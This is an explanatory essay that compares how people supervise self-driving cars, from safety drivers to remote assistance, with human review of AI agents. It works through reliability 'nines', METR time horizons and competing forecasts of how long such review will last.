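# Safety drivers and remote operators in self-driving cars as a precedent for human review of AI agents

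## How self-driving cars and AI agents are supervised

In a self-driving car, software steers, brakes and accelerates. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions on a computer. For example, it might search a code base for a fault, fix it and run the tests. Both make mistakes, so people supervise both. Self-driving cars have the longer history, and some forecasters use it to estimate how long people will keep checking agents' work.

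Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving development at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, rode in a Waymo car in Palo Alto around 2014. He told Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that the ride was perfect and that he thought at the time the technology was very close. About twelve years later, in February 2026, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and still had about 70 people on duty at any given time to advise them, as the company disclosed in *Advice, not control* (2026).

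### The stages of supervision

Companies have taken people out of the cars gradually. Testing starts with a safety driver, a trained person who sits at the wheel, watches the automated system and takes over when needed. A disengagement occurs when, during testing, the automated system switches off or the safety driver takes control because of a failure or a safety concern. California has required companies to report disengagements every year since 2014, according to the state Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). The requirement covers testing on public roads but not cars that operate under a deployment permit, the last permit a company obtains.

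A company may next move its employee from the driver's seat to a passenger seat. Audacy, an American radio company, reported that Tesla kept human safety monitors inside each vehicle during testing and early deployments of its robotaxis. Someone in a passenger seat cannot steer away from danger as a safety driver can, so at this stage the company relies on the software for almost every manoeuvre.

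Then the car drives empty or with only riders in it, and the staff work from a remote centre. The last step is to widen the operating domain, meaning the roads, areas, speeds and weather in which a vehicle is allowed and designed to drive itself. In California, the domain is set out in writing. Waymo (2024) sent the state's Public Utilities Commission a statement and map of the domain that the DMV had just approved, and a safety plan revised for a planned expansion. Regulators can also shrink a domain. Under the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the department can limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions when public safety requires it.

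The same rules, which the DMV approved in April 2026, require a manufacturer to test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply for deployment (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Each test phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

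In remote assistance, a person elsewhere advises the vehicle, usually at its request, while the vehicle continues to drive itself. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where cones are arranged unusually. The car's software asks a remote human agent which lane the cones close. The agent checks live camera feeds and a three-dimensional picture of what the car's sensors detect, then answers. The software combines the answer with its own sensor data and may reject the answer. In harder cases, the agent can propose a path.

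Remote driving means that a person elsewhere directly controls a car's steering, braking or speed. Tesla allows it as a last resort. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who questioned seven companies about their remote staff in February 2026, Tesla said an operator can take control of a vehicle that is stopped or moving at up to 2 mph, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. This lets Tesla move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

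Other companies rule this out or nearly do. Aurora (2026) built its driverless trucks so that nobody can steer or brake them from outside. May Mobility's staff suggest or approve manoeuvres outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour, but have no access to the controls. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained worker prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but told the senator that it had never used the tool outside training.

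The line between advising a car and driving it is disputed. The safety researcher Philip Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that Waymo has remote human drivers "in a very real sense", though they are not full teleoperators. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes an incident that supports this view. Federal investigators found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave it wrong information. The software could have rejected the advice but did not. Remote assistants don't have to react in a fraction of a second, but their errors can still affect how the car drives. All seven companies use remote staff, and all refused to disclose how often those staff intervene, so outsiders don't know how often such errors could occur.

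When a vehicle cannot continue, it makes a safe stop, for instance by pulling over. Engineers call the resulting state a minimal risk condition. Aurora requires its trucks to reach this state even if no remote specialist answers a request, and Waymo's cars look for a place to pull over if they lose their connection. Sometimes a roadside crew then has to retrieve the car. The safe stop makes a large difference to staffing because a remote assistant, unlike a safety driver, does not have to be ready at every moment. If the assistant answers late, the passenger is usually waiting in a stopped vehicle.

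### Failure rates, nines and the long tail

Reliability is easiest to treat as a failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by the number of miles, trips or tasks. Engineers often count reliability in nines. Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so a system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine, and one that succeeds 99% of the time has two. The best-known comparison between self-driving cars and AI agents is based on Karpathy's view that each further nine takes about the same amount of work.

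The count depends on the unit. Waymo reported over four million miles and over 400,000 rides a week, or roughly ten miles a ride. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a car fails once in 100,000 miles on average:

| Unit | Chance of a failure | Success rate | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mile | 1 in 100,000 | 99.999% | 5 |
| One ride of 10 miles | about 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | 4 |
| 1,000 miles of driving | about 1 in 100 | 99% | 2 |

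Every row describes the same car, and a fleet of these cars driving four million miles a week would fail about 40 times a week. Comparing a car's nines with an agent's therefore means little without stating the units, since one agent task may represent a minute of human work and another a week. Improvement is easier to compare than absolute reliability because, while failures are rare, a tenfold drop in the failure rate adds one nine in every row. The definition of failure also matters, since a safe stop in a traffic lane and a collision both count as failures, but their rates can differ by several nines.

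A car that failed once in every 100 miles would still complete about nine out of ten 10-mile rides without a fault. A faultless demonstration like the ride in Palo Alto is therefore likely even from a car that is far too unreliable to carry the public without a safety driver.

The rest of the explanation is the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together cause most of the remaining failures. The oddly placed cones are one example. Another is a shooting in Austin, which Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) presents as exposing the limits of remote supervision when a vehicle or the public needs urgent intervention. If there were 1,000 such situations, and a car met each one once in ten million miles and could not handle it, the car would fail about once every 10,000 miles. A company that drove California's minimum of 50,000 test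 miles would run into about five of them, and fixing all five would lower the failure rate by only half a percent. Common faults show up early, and fixing each one helps a lot. After that, engineers have to find the rare faults before they can fix them, or build software that can handle situations it has never met.

### Human review of AI agents

Human review of an agent means that a person checks, approves or can interrupt its work before the effects are final. The forms of review differ mainly in how much of the person's time they take.

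In the most demanding form of supervision, the agent pauses before each action, such as running a command, deleting a file or sending a message, and a person allows or refuses it. May Mobility has a similar arrangement, but its staff review only unusual manoeuvres. A person can instead watch the agent work and interrupt when something looks wrong, as a safety driver does.

When people review finished work, they wait until the agent is done before checking it. For example, a programmer reads an agent's proposed change before it is added to the shared code. Driving has no real counterpart to this, because nobody can inspect a journey and then decide whether it should take place. Finally, a reviewer may check only a sample of the work, as Tesla does when it randomly audits its remote operators' help sessions. Sampling shows how often errors occur and who or what causes them, but it can stop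 an error only if the work containing it is sampled and checked before taking effect.

Other self-driving terms apply loosely to AI agents. The closest equivalent of an operating domain is the set of files, accounts and tools that an agent has permission to use. In a safe stop, the agent would halt and hand the task back, ideally without leaving a database half changed.

### Time horizons

The most widely used measure of agents' ability is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a stated probability. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying skilled people to do it. It then runs the agent on each task, typically six times, and fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success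 for each length of task. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. *Time Horizon 1.1* describes the January 2026 version, which has 228 tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours.

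The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% one, and Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple explanation. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of making an error in every minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take, and that any error makes the whole task fail. If the agent has an 80% chance of finishing a task of a given length, its chance of finishing one three times as long is 0.8³, or about 51%. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon. By the same reasoning, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon about a seventieth, and each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten.

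Measured gaps are wider than that. Kwa and colleagues found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that the tested models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. METR's original figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (2025). Ord has since withdrawn the assumption of a constant failure rate, and concludes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk of failure probably falls as a task proceeds.

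That may be the wrong conclusion to draw from the curve. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that such a curve can also arise when every task has a constant failure rate but some tasks are harder than others of the same length. METR's breakdown for GPT-5 shows such differences. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is fairly good news for reviewers if they can recognise the tasks the agent always fails in advance, because they could then concentrate on those and check the others lightly.

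METR does not report a 99% horizon, although a 99% success rate is closer to the level at which someone might stop checking. Measuring it would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

### Three forecasts

Forecasts differ on how long people will keep reviewing the work of AI agents, and it is unclear whether self-driving cars are a good guide. The slow forecast, which draws on Karpathy's experience at Tesla, is that review will last about a decade or more. The fast forecast is that it will end much sooner than it did for cars. The changed-role forecast is that there will be less review, and it will take a different form, but it will not end.

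## The forecast that review of agents will last about a decade

The best-known version of the slow forecast came from Karpathy, who told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that this would be the decade of agents. He was responding to people in the industry who had called 2025 the year of agents. He used "agent" to mean something like an employee or intern whom a company would hire. He said that Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, Claude and Codex, could not yet do such a person's work because they were not intelligent enough, could not use a computer well enough and did not remember what people told them. He expected these problems to take about ten years to fix.

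Karpathy's ten years was an intuitive estimate. When Patel asked why a decade and not one year or fifty, he cited about 15 years of watching AI predictions turn out right or wrong, and said "it just feels like a decade to me". Self-driving cars came up later in the conversation, as experience that strengthened the estimate. He was also forecasting when agents could do an employee's job, and companies check their employees' work too, so agents that reached that level might still be reviewed. His decade is a forecast about review only if people check agents closely until they are as dependable as a competent employee, and then largely stop.

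### The march of nines

Karpathy argues from self-driving cars that a good demonstration is only an early step toward a reliable product. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that drove itself on roads in 1986, almost three decades before his own faultless ride in a Waymo. He told Patel that a system that works 90% of the time makes a good demonstration but has reached only its first nine. It still needs a second, third, fourth and fifth, and he said each takes the same amount of work, because engineers must keep fixing the situations in which the product fails. He recalled that in about five years at Tesla, his team went through "maybe three nines or two nines", with more still to go.

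The gap between a demonstration and a product is widest where failure can do great harm. Karpathy includes production software here, since one mistake can create a security hole that leaks millions of people's Social Security numbers. He thinks the possible harm from bad software is almost unlimited. He makes an exception for much of vibe coding, in which someone describes a program to an AI model and uses the result with little checking.

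These steps amount to a simple formula:

years left = (nines needed − nines reached) × years per nine

Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of its tasks (one nine) and a company will stop reviewing its work at 99.999% (five nines). If Tesla gained two or three nines in five years, each nine took about 1.7 to 2.5 years. At that rate, the agent would need another 6.7 to 10 years of review to gain the remaining four nines. If the company required only 99.9%, review would last another 3.3 to 5 years. The answer depends heavily on how many nines an agent needs, which Karpathy did not specify, although he counted up to a fifth nine when he explained the idea.

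It also depends on the length of the task, because each step adds another chance of error. If any error ruins the task, as in Ord's simple model, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing a 100-step task.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
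| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

An agent reliable enough for 100-step tasks would need one more nine of per-step reliability, or roughly two more years of work at Tesla's pace, to be equally reliable on 1,000-step tasks. Companies might therefore stop reviewing short tasks well before long ones.

The table understates how well an agent performs if it catches its own mistakes. A coding agent that runs the tests, sees one fail and corrects the code has taken a wrong step but can still complete the task. For such an agent, the figure in the left-hand column should be the share of steps that contain no error, or only an error the agent later repairs.

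### What the numbers rest on

The long delay between a good demonstration and a product is publicly documented. The figure for Tesla's pace comes from one engineer, who recalled it three years after he left the company and was unsure of it. He also didn't say whether he was counting failures per mile, per trip or per manoeuvre. Using three nines instead of two changes the answer in the example from 10 years to 6.7.

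The claim that every nine takes the same amount of work is empirical and can be tested against companies' records of failures. The long tail is a reason to suspect that later nines take more work. If engineers can fix a fault only after a car has encountered it, each nine requires about ten times as many miles as the one before. The work per nine could still be constant if the fleet grew fast enough to collect those miles, or if the software could handle unfamiliar situations.

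Karpathy also said that each nine takes the same amount of work, whereas the formula requires each nine to take the same amount of time. The two are equivalent only if a company does the same amount of work every year. An AI company that doubled its useful research effort would halve the years per nine, even if Karpathy is right about the work. Tesla's figure therefore reflects the size and tools of one team between 2017 and 2022 as well as the difficulty of the problem.

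### Objections to the comparison

Patel raised several objections with Karpathy, some of which he had heard from other people. One was that self-driving took so long because driving demands unusual reliability. He said a human driver makes a mistake "every 400,000 miles or every seven years", and that a coding agent would be much harder to release if it had to go seven years without a mistake.

The two figures are inconsistent, because covering 400,000 miles in seven years means driving about 57,000 miles a year. A motorist who drives 13,000 miles a year, which is closer to normal in the United States, would cover only 91,000 miles in seven years and would need about 31 years to reach 400,000. Patel presumably also meant something like a crash, since drivers make small mistakes far more often. The error changes the argument little, because the two distances differ by a factor of about 4.4,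 which is about two-thirds of a nine, or between one and two years at Tesla's pace.

Karpathy replied that production software needs similar reliability. Patel added in support that an agent writes code constantly, so it produces seven years' worth of human output in much less than seven years. A thousand agents working at human speed would produce that much in under three days. Karpathy also said that software engineering may be the harder problem, because it is much broader than driving, which is a single activity.

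The number of failures depends on the failure rate and the volume of work, but how many nines of reliability an agent needs also depends on how much harm each failure does. A company can tolerate an easily undone mistake in a draft or prototype, so one or two nines (90% or 99%) may be enough for that work. Karpathy accepts this for vibe coding. His forecast is therefore strongest for agents that change important systems directly, and the objection holds for much other work.

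Patel also argued that much of the time spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense. A car had to recognise its surroundings and cope with sights that differed slightly from its training, such as a person waving traffic down the road. Large language models, and models that also handle images, already have much of this ability. Putting an agent to work in a new field might therefore be like taking a working self-driving car to another city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

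Karpathy only partly disagreed. He granted that language models are more general than driving software, and that a special-purpose system may even be harder to build. But he said that language models still make mistakes and have many gaps to fill, and he was unsure how much they provide without further work. Neither man had a figure for the share of the work that went into perception. If perception took up half of Tesla's effort in those five years, the other half produced the two or three nines, and the 6.7 to 10 years in the example would shrink to between 3.3 and 5.

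Karpathy conceded more on two other differences between cars and agents. A car has to react at once, which limits the size of the model it can run, while most office work can wait for a larger model to respond. Each additional self-driving taxi also requires a new car, whereas another copy of an agent costs little. Karpathy replied that "bits are a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world, and that he expected industry to adopt agents much faster. But he thought agents would face their own versions of the legal, insurance and social problems that cars have faced, including people who put traffic cones on Waymos to disable them.

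He did not accept, however, that self-driving had taken a decade, because he considers it unfinished. He counts it as finished when cars drive themselves at such a scale that people no longer need a driving licence. He called Waymo's service uneconomical and noted that people in remote centres still help the cars. By his count, self-driving had been under way for almost 40 years in 2025, so a decade for agents would be much faster. He draws on cars for the pattern of a quick demonstration followed by slow gains in reliability, and bases the figure of a decade on his general experience of AI.

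### Other arguments from self-driving cars

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. Cars improved in a similar loop. Better software let them drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the software. AlphaZero needed a few hours, while cars took more than two decades because safety limited how far a company could scale up each round.

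In this account, the delay arises because a company can tolerate only so much real-world failure while its system is learning. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same limit has held back agents. Mistakes in booking travel or replying to a customer are far less serious than mistakes in driving, but they are still too serious for an agent to learn freely by making them. Much of the knowledge that agents need is also unwritten, so they may have to learn it separately in each industry, or even in each organisation.

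They give an example of a misleading test from medicine. Epic, which makes hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied in part on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly predicting sepsis from the treatment for sepsis, and even perfect results would not have justified removing the doctor.

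Narayanan and Kapoor apply their argument to work that is hard to simulate and in which errors have serious consequences, so it is weaker for some agents than for others. A coding agent can practise on a copy of a program, where a bad change harms nobody, and run automatic tests to check whether the change worked. This makes it closer to AlphaZero than a self-driving car is, at least until it has to work on a live system.

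Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that cautious companies have done better in the self-driving car industry. Waymo expanded conservatively and leads the market, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit took more risks and failed. If the same holds for agents, companies have a commercial reason to keep checking agents' work. However, these three companies and Tesla are a small sample, and Waymo also had a very rich parent company. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect people to approve every action an agent takes. They regard that as an extreme form of oversight that removes much of the benefit of automation. It also tends to lead reviewers to approve actions without properly checking them.

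The roboticist Rodney Brooks tested his scepticism in public by publishing dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and space travel on 1 January 2018, and he has marked them every year since. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) also lists 20 forecasts about self-driving that leading executives made by 2017. The dates for 18 of them have passed, and none of those 18 has come true, even late.

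This is good evidence that people who build a technology can be far too optimistic about it, although executives who are raising money or selling cars have a reason to name early dates. Brooks has mostly done better, but one of his predictions shows how hard it is to say when supervision has ended. He said that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By his own account, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like this eight years early. He doesn't count it as a clear miss, because people still help the cars remotely. A forecast that review of agents will last a decade could end in the same dispute if agents work unattended but still call on people for help.

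Brooks separately predicts that from 2026 to 2035 companies will surround language models with mechanisms that constrain them, which he says have yet to be invented for most applications. He credits coding assistants with real progress and attributes it to this kind of specialisation and control. His prediction only partly fits the slow forecast. It implies that companies won't trust a language model on its own during the coming decade, but the constraints could be software rather than human review.

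### What Karpathy has said since

Karpathy's opinion of coding agents changed within months of the interview. In October 2025 he said that agents "just don't work". In February 2026 he wrote in a post that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", though he said there were a number of caveats (quoted in Willison, 2026). In March he said on the podcast No Priors that he didn't think he had typed a line of code since December, according to *The Loopy Era of AI* (Dhaka, 2026).

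Karpathy described the change in more detail at an event held by the investment firm Sequoia (Karpathy, 2026, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*). Earlier agents had produced useful pieces of code that he sometimes had to edit. With the models available in December, he recalled, the pieces "just came out fine", he kept asking for larger ones, and he could not remember when he had last corrected the agent.

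He still wanted people to supervise the work, and gave an example from MenuGen, an app he had built that illustrates restaurant menus. Users signed in with a Google account and paid through Stripe, a payment service. His agent tried to credit each payment to the right user by matching the email addresses on the two accounts. Many people use different addresses, so some customers could have paid and received nothing. The mistake is easy to miss because the code works for anyone who uses one address for both, perhaps including the person testing it.

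Karpathy attributed such lapses to uneven training. AI companies can train models intensively on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, but the models are much less dependable on other tasks. A model that could reorganise 100,000 lines of code might still advise someone who wants to wash their car to walk to a car wash 50 metres away. As long as this unevenness lasts, he said, "you need to be in the loop". He saw no fundamental obstacle to improving agents' poor taste in code.

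The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* calls Karpathy's change of view a dramatic reversal. Willison's (2025) comment on the original interview supports a narrower reading. Willison pointed out that Karpathy had been talking about agents that learn continually and could replace a human employee, while coding agents that are good at using tools had already arrived. Progress in coding agents does not refute a ten-year forecast for agents that could replace an employee.

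Even so, Karpathy's later remarks weaken the forecast. In October, his standard was an employee or an intern, and he said that agents fell short of it. By the Sequoia talk, he said that "the agents are like interns". An intern's work still needs review, but agents had reached the lower end of his scale in about six months. The sudden improvement he describes also fits poorly with steady progress. He gave no failure rates, so we can't tell how many nines of reliability it added. If it added even one, agents gained it far faster than Tesla did.

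Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026 to help start a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. He now has a professional stake in the success of agents, though he made all the statements above before the move was announced. His new job also bears on his forecast, because if Claude speeds up the research, Anthropic will do more work each year and each nine will take less time, even if it requires as much work as before.

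## Two opposing forecasts: a faster end to review, or a lasting change of role

Two groups reject Karpathy's forecast of a decade, for opposite reasons. One expects agents to become dependable much sooner than cars did. The other doubts that agents will ever operate without people, and points out that self-driving cars still have human staff supporting them.

### Why review might end sooner

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that Karpathy's estimate of a decade for agents "seems like an eternity". He would find it "slow but less crazy" if Karpathy meant artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Karpathy defines as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person.

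Mowshowitz mainly objected to the assumption of steady progress. Investment in AI is huge and AI already speeds up AI research, so he thinks it "rather crazy" to expect 2025 to 2035 to resemble 2015 to 2025. He also rejected Karpathy's view that data, hardware and algorithms must all improve together. He assumes researchers would still make a great deal of progress if they had to keep one ingredient, such as the model's architecture, as it was in OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020, but could use today's methods and budgets for everything else. One persistent weakness therefore need not hold agents back for ten years.

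Karpathy and Mowshowitz disagree less about timelines than their tone suggests. Karpathy wrote after the interview that his timelines were five to ten times longer than those at San Francisco AI parties, which implies that the partygoers expected AGI in one or two years. Mowshowitz said his own circle expected it in four to ten years.

One argument for a faster end to review is that language models start with broad knowledge, which Patel compared to taking a working self-driving car to a new city. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, and Narayanan debated how much this helps in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Cotra asked what would happen if skills that models learn from code, games and simulations carried over to messier work, such as booking flights. Agents would then have less need to learn each job by making mistakes in it, as cars had to on the road. Narayanan's argument for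 slow progress depends on that need, and he agreed that such a result would be strong evidence against him. He would also be convinced by an agent that could reliably plan a wedding, even if it were slow and expensive because it checked everything three times, but he had seen no sign that extra computing power alone could produce one.

Improvements can also spread more widely than in cars. A Waymo software update improves only Waymo's fleet, but when an AI company releases a better model, customers in every field can switch to it almost at once. This fits Karpathy's account of how suddenly coding agents improved in December 2025. But a fault in a new model spreads just as quickly, so a careful company might bring back some review after each release.

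### Testing and retrying

Many agents work on tasks that a computer can check, and they can try again if the check fails. Suppose an agent gets 90% of its tasks right, and automatic tests pass all of its correct work and catch 95% of its faulty work. Out of 1,000 results, the tests pass the 900 correct ones and five of the 100 faulty ones. The company accepts these 905 results, of which about 0.6% are faulty, and sends the other 95 back to the agent. The tests cut the failure rate about eighteenfold without any improvement in the model, whereas Tesla needed roughly two years for each nine, or tenfold cut.

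In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes a chip company that, long before agents existed, did not review code by default because its engineers trusted their tests. The company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Engineers still asked for a review when they thought code was particularly tricky. Luu adds that someone who has spent 20 years on testing does it much better than someone who gives it 5% of their time, so other companies may find the company's approach hard to copy.

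Agents also seem to do best where checking is easy. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that agents' 50% time horizon on easy-to-verify software engineering (SWE) tasks is around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. The author had expected a factor of about four.

The benefit depends on how much faulty work the tests catch. If the tests in the example caught only half of it, 50 of the 950 accepted results would be faulty, and the failure rate would fall only from 10% to about 5%. Gavran, in *AI drivers cannot just pass the road test*, gives a reason to expect weak tests. A few tests can reassure us about a person's code because we know how people think and what mistakes they tend to make. An agent's mistakes can be much stranger, so tests designed around human mistakes may miss them.

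Retrying has a similar weakness. Some benchmarks report pass@10, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in ten attempts. An agent that succeeds half the time would score 99.9% if its attempts were independent, but someone would still have to pick out the correct attempts. In *Be right*, Brooker (2026) objects that the score means little if the other nine attempts were wrong in ways that matter and are hard to notice. He wants benchmarks to measure how severe failures are as well as how often they occur.

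### Exponential progress

The speed of measured progress has led forecasters to move their dates both later and earlier. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, depicted a leading AI company widely using superhuman coders by March 2027. By January 2026, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast (the date he thought as likely to be too early as too late) had slipped to late 2029, and co-author Eli Lifland's to early 2032, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026). In April 2026, both moved their dates about a year and a half earlier, partly because METR's time horizon was doubling every four months, rather than the five and a half they had assumed, and partly because coding agents had impressed them in real use.

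AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave Kokotajlo's new median as mid-2028, and the group's forecasts shortened slightly again in its next update. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were by then moving about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the superhuman coders that the scenario predicted for March 2027 would arrive between about May 2027 and January 2028. FutureSearch, whose forecasters contributed to the original timelines, moved its date only from 2032 to 2031. It still expects research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and friction with governments to slow progress.

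Forecast dates that move by a year and a half in a few months depend heavily on the latest data, and steep trends can't always continue. Wiblin (2026) notes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing on the same trend, it would equal world GDP in 2028. He found the evidence of faster progress impressive but less decisive than it looked. In July 2026 models still struggled with complex real-world work, and he counts the gap between clean and messy tasks among the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting.

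Mowshowitz thinks self-driving cars are also on an exponential curve, though most people have yet to notice. Waymo gave 100,000 rides a week in August 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every six months. He estimated that Americans take about 100 million taxi and ride-hailing trips a week, so even fast growth was hard to see in national statistics. Growth then slowed, and early in 2026 Waymo was giving a little over 400,000 rides a week. The number of rides also depends mostly on how many cars a company runs, so it is a poor measure of how fast the company's failure rate is falling.

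Most of these forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, and human review could continue after AI reaches those milestones. Kokotajlo's median forecast is for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Such a company might still pay engineers to check the AI's work.

Karpathy and Mowshowitz came closer to forecasting the future of human review. Karpathy told Patel that people would remain "in the loop" for a transitional period, but that in the long term this "probably goes away". Mowshowitz agreed with the long-term forecast but did not expect the transition to last very long, though he left open what "very long" might mean.

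### Why people might stay

Karpathy also made the best-known statement of the changed-role forecast. He told Patel that "we've moved" the person who used to sit in a self-driving car "to somewhere where you can't see them". He admitted that he was guessing about how Waymo's system worked. The staffing figures Waymo disclosed in February 2026 support his claim, but they also show that few people were left for each car.

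Karpathy expects something similar in office work. In a call centre, he would expect AIs to handle 80% of the volume and pass the other 20% to people, some of whom would supervise teams of five AIs. Suppose the centre began with 100 workers and each AI handled as many calls as one worker. Twenty people would take the calls passed on by the AIs and 16 would supervise the 80 AIs, so 36 of the 100 jobs would remain. He also thinks some companies might cut too many jobs and have to rehire within a year or two.

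David Mindell, a historian and engineer at MIT, argued in his 2015 book *Our Robots, Ourselves* that automation tends to change people's role rather than end it. He based this on machines that work in extreme environments. "There are 40 years' worth of examples," he said in MIT News' *Robots and us*. Engineers expected submersibles to explore the sea floor alone, but as communications improved, the vehicles turned out to be more useful when they had at least a little contact with people. NASA first planned for computers to fly the Apollo astronauts to the Moon as passengers, but the astronauts handled the landings with a computer's help.

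Mindell also disputes the idea that the most automated machine is the most advanced. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why Fully Autonomous Robot Cars Hail From the 20th Century*, he argued that Soviet spacecraft were more automated than American ones mainly because Soviet computers were worse. Better computers let NASA give its astronauts a more useful role. On a scale of automation from 1 to 10, he wanted engineers to aim for a "perfect five", at which people and machines work together and people can turn the automation on when it helps.

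Hathaway, in a review of *Our Robots, Ourselves*, lists three beliefs that Mindell calls myths:

- Technology progresses from direct human control, through remote control, to full autonomy.
- Machines take over human jobs one for one.
- Robots can operate entirely on their own.

Mindell thinks automation "transforms but does not eliminate" human involvement and often makes the remaining work more complex. He prefers to ask where the people are, who they are, what they are doing and when.

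Mindell predicted that Google's fully driverless design would not be the most successful one. He expected full autonomy only in well-controlled places such as Disney World, college campuses and military bases. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now carries the public through large cities with nobody at the wheel. He was wrong about the need for a driver in the car, but right that people would remain somewhere in the network.

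His examples may also be unrepresentative. Spacecraft and research submersibles cost so much that their operators' pay is a small part of the total. A supervisor's pay can make a taxi or software agent business unprofitable, so the company has a much stronger reason to do without a supervisor.

The claim that people will stay is also hard to refute if any involvement counts. Hathaway highlights the line "Only a rock is truly autonomous," and by that standard a company with one engineer and a million agents would confirm the forecast. A useful forecast has to include how much human work will remain and whether people will still check what agents do.

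Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, explains why the need for help could keep shrinking without reaching zero. When a car gets through an unfamiliar situation with a person's advice, the company can use the case as training data, so cars need less help later. But Miller considers the number of possible situations effectively infinite. A company that waited for a car able to handle all of them would wait forever, while human drivers kept causing roughly 40,000 deaths a year in the United States.

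Miller therefore treats remote assistance as normal infrastructure, like air traffic control. Taxi drivers radio their dispatchers and lorry drivers consult their managers, and nobody concludes that they can't drive. He criticises companies for preferring not to draw attention to remote assistance and regulators for being slow to plan for it. The comparison with air traffic control is imperfect, because controllers coordinate aircraft that share airspace and would be needed even if every pilot were perfect. Self-driving cars usually need help because their software can't determine what to do with enough confidence, so better software could remove much of the need.

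### The last 1%

People who remain in a mostly automated job might become more valuable as the machines improve. Patel argued that if AI does 99% of a job, the person who does the last 1% is a bottleneck for the rest. Wages might therefore rise until automation reached 99%, then collapse once the last 1% was automated too. His examples were the employee in the front seat of an early Waymo and radiologists, who are much harder to replace because they train for years. Karpathy thought radiology was too messy to be a good example and suggested watching call centres.

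If a job used to take 100 hours and AI now does 99 of them almost instantly, the person who does the remaining hour can complete 100 jobs in the time that one used to take. Total human work still falls by 99% if demand stays the same, and demand would have to grow a hundredfold to keep everyone as busy as before.

Mowshowitz replied that a task can be essential and still pay badly. If almost anyone can do the last 1% of the work and plenty of people want to do it, it may pay quite little. In his view, wages rise only if suitable people are scarce or the remaining work demands more skill. He thinks radiologists are scarce, but reviewers of routine office work might not be.

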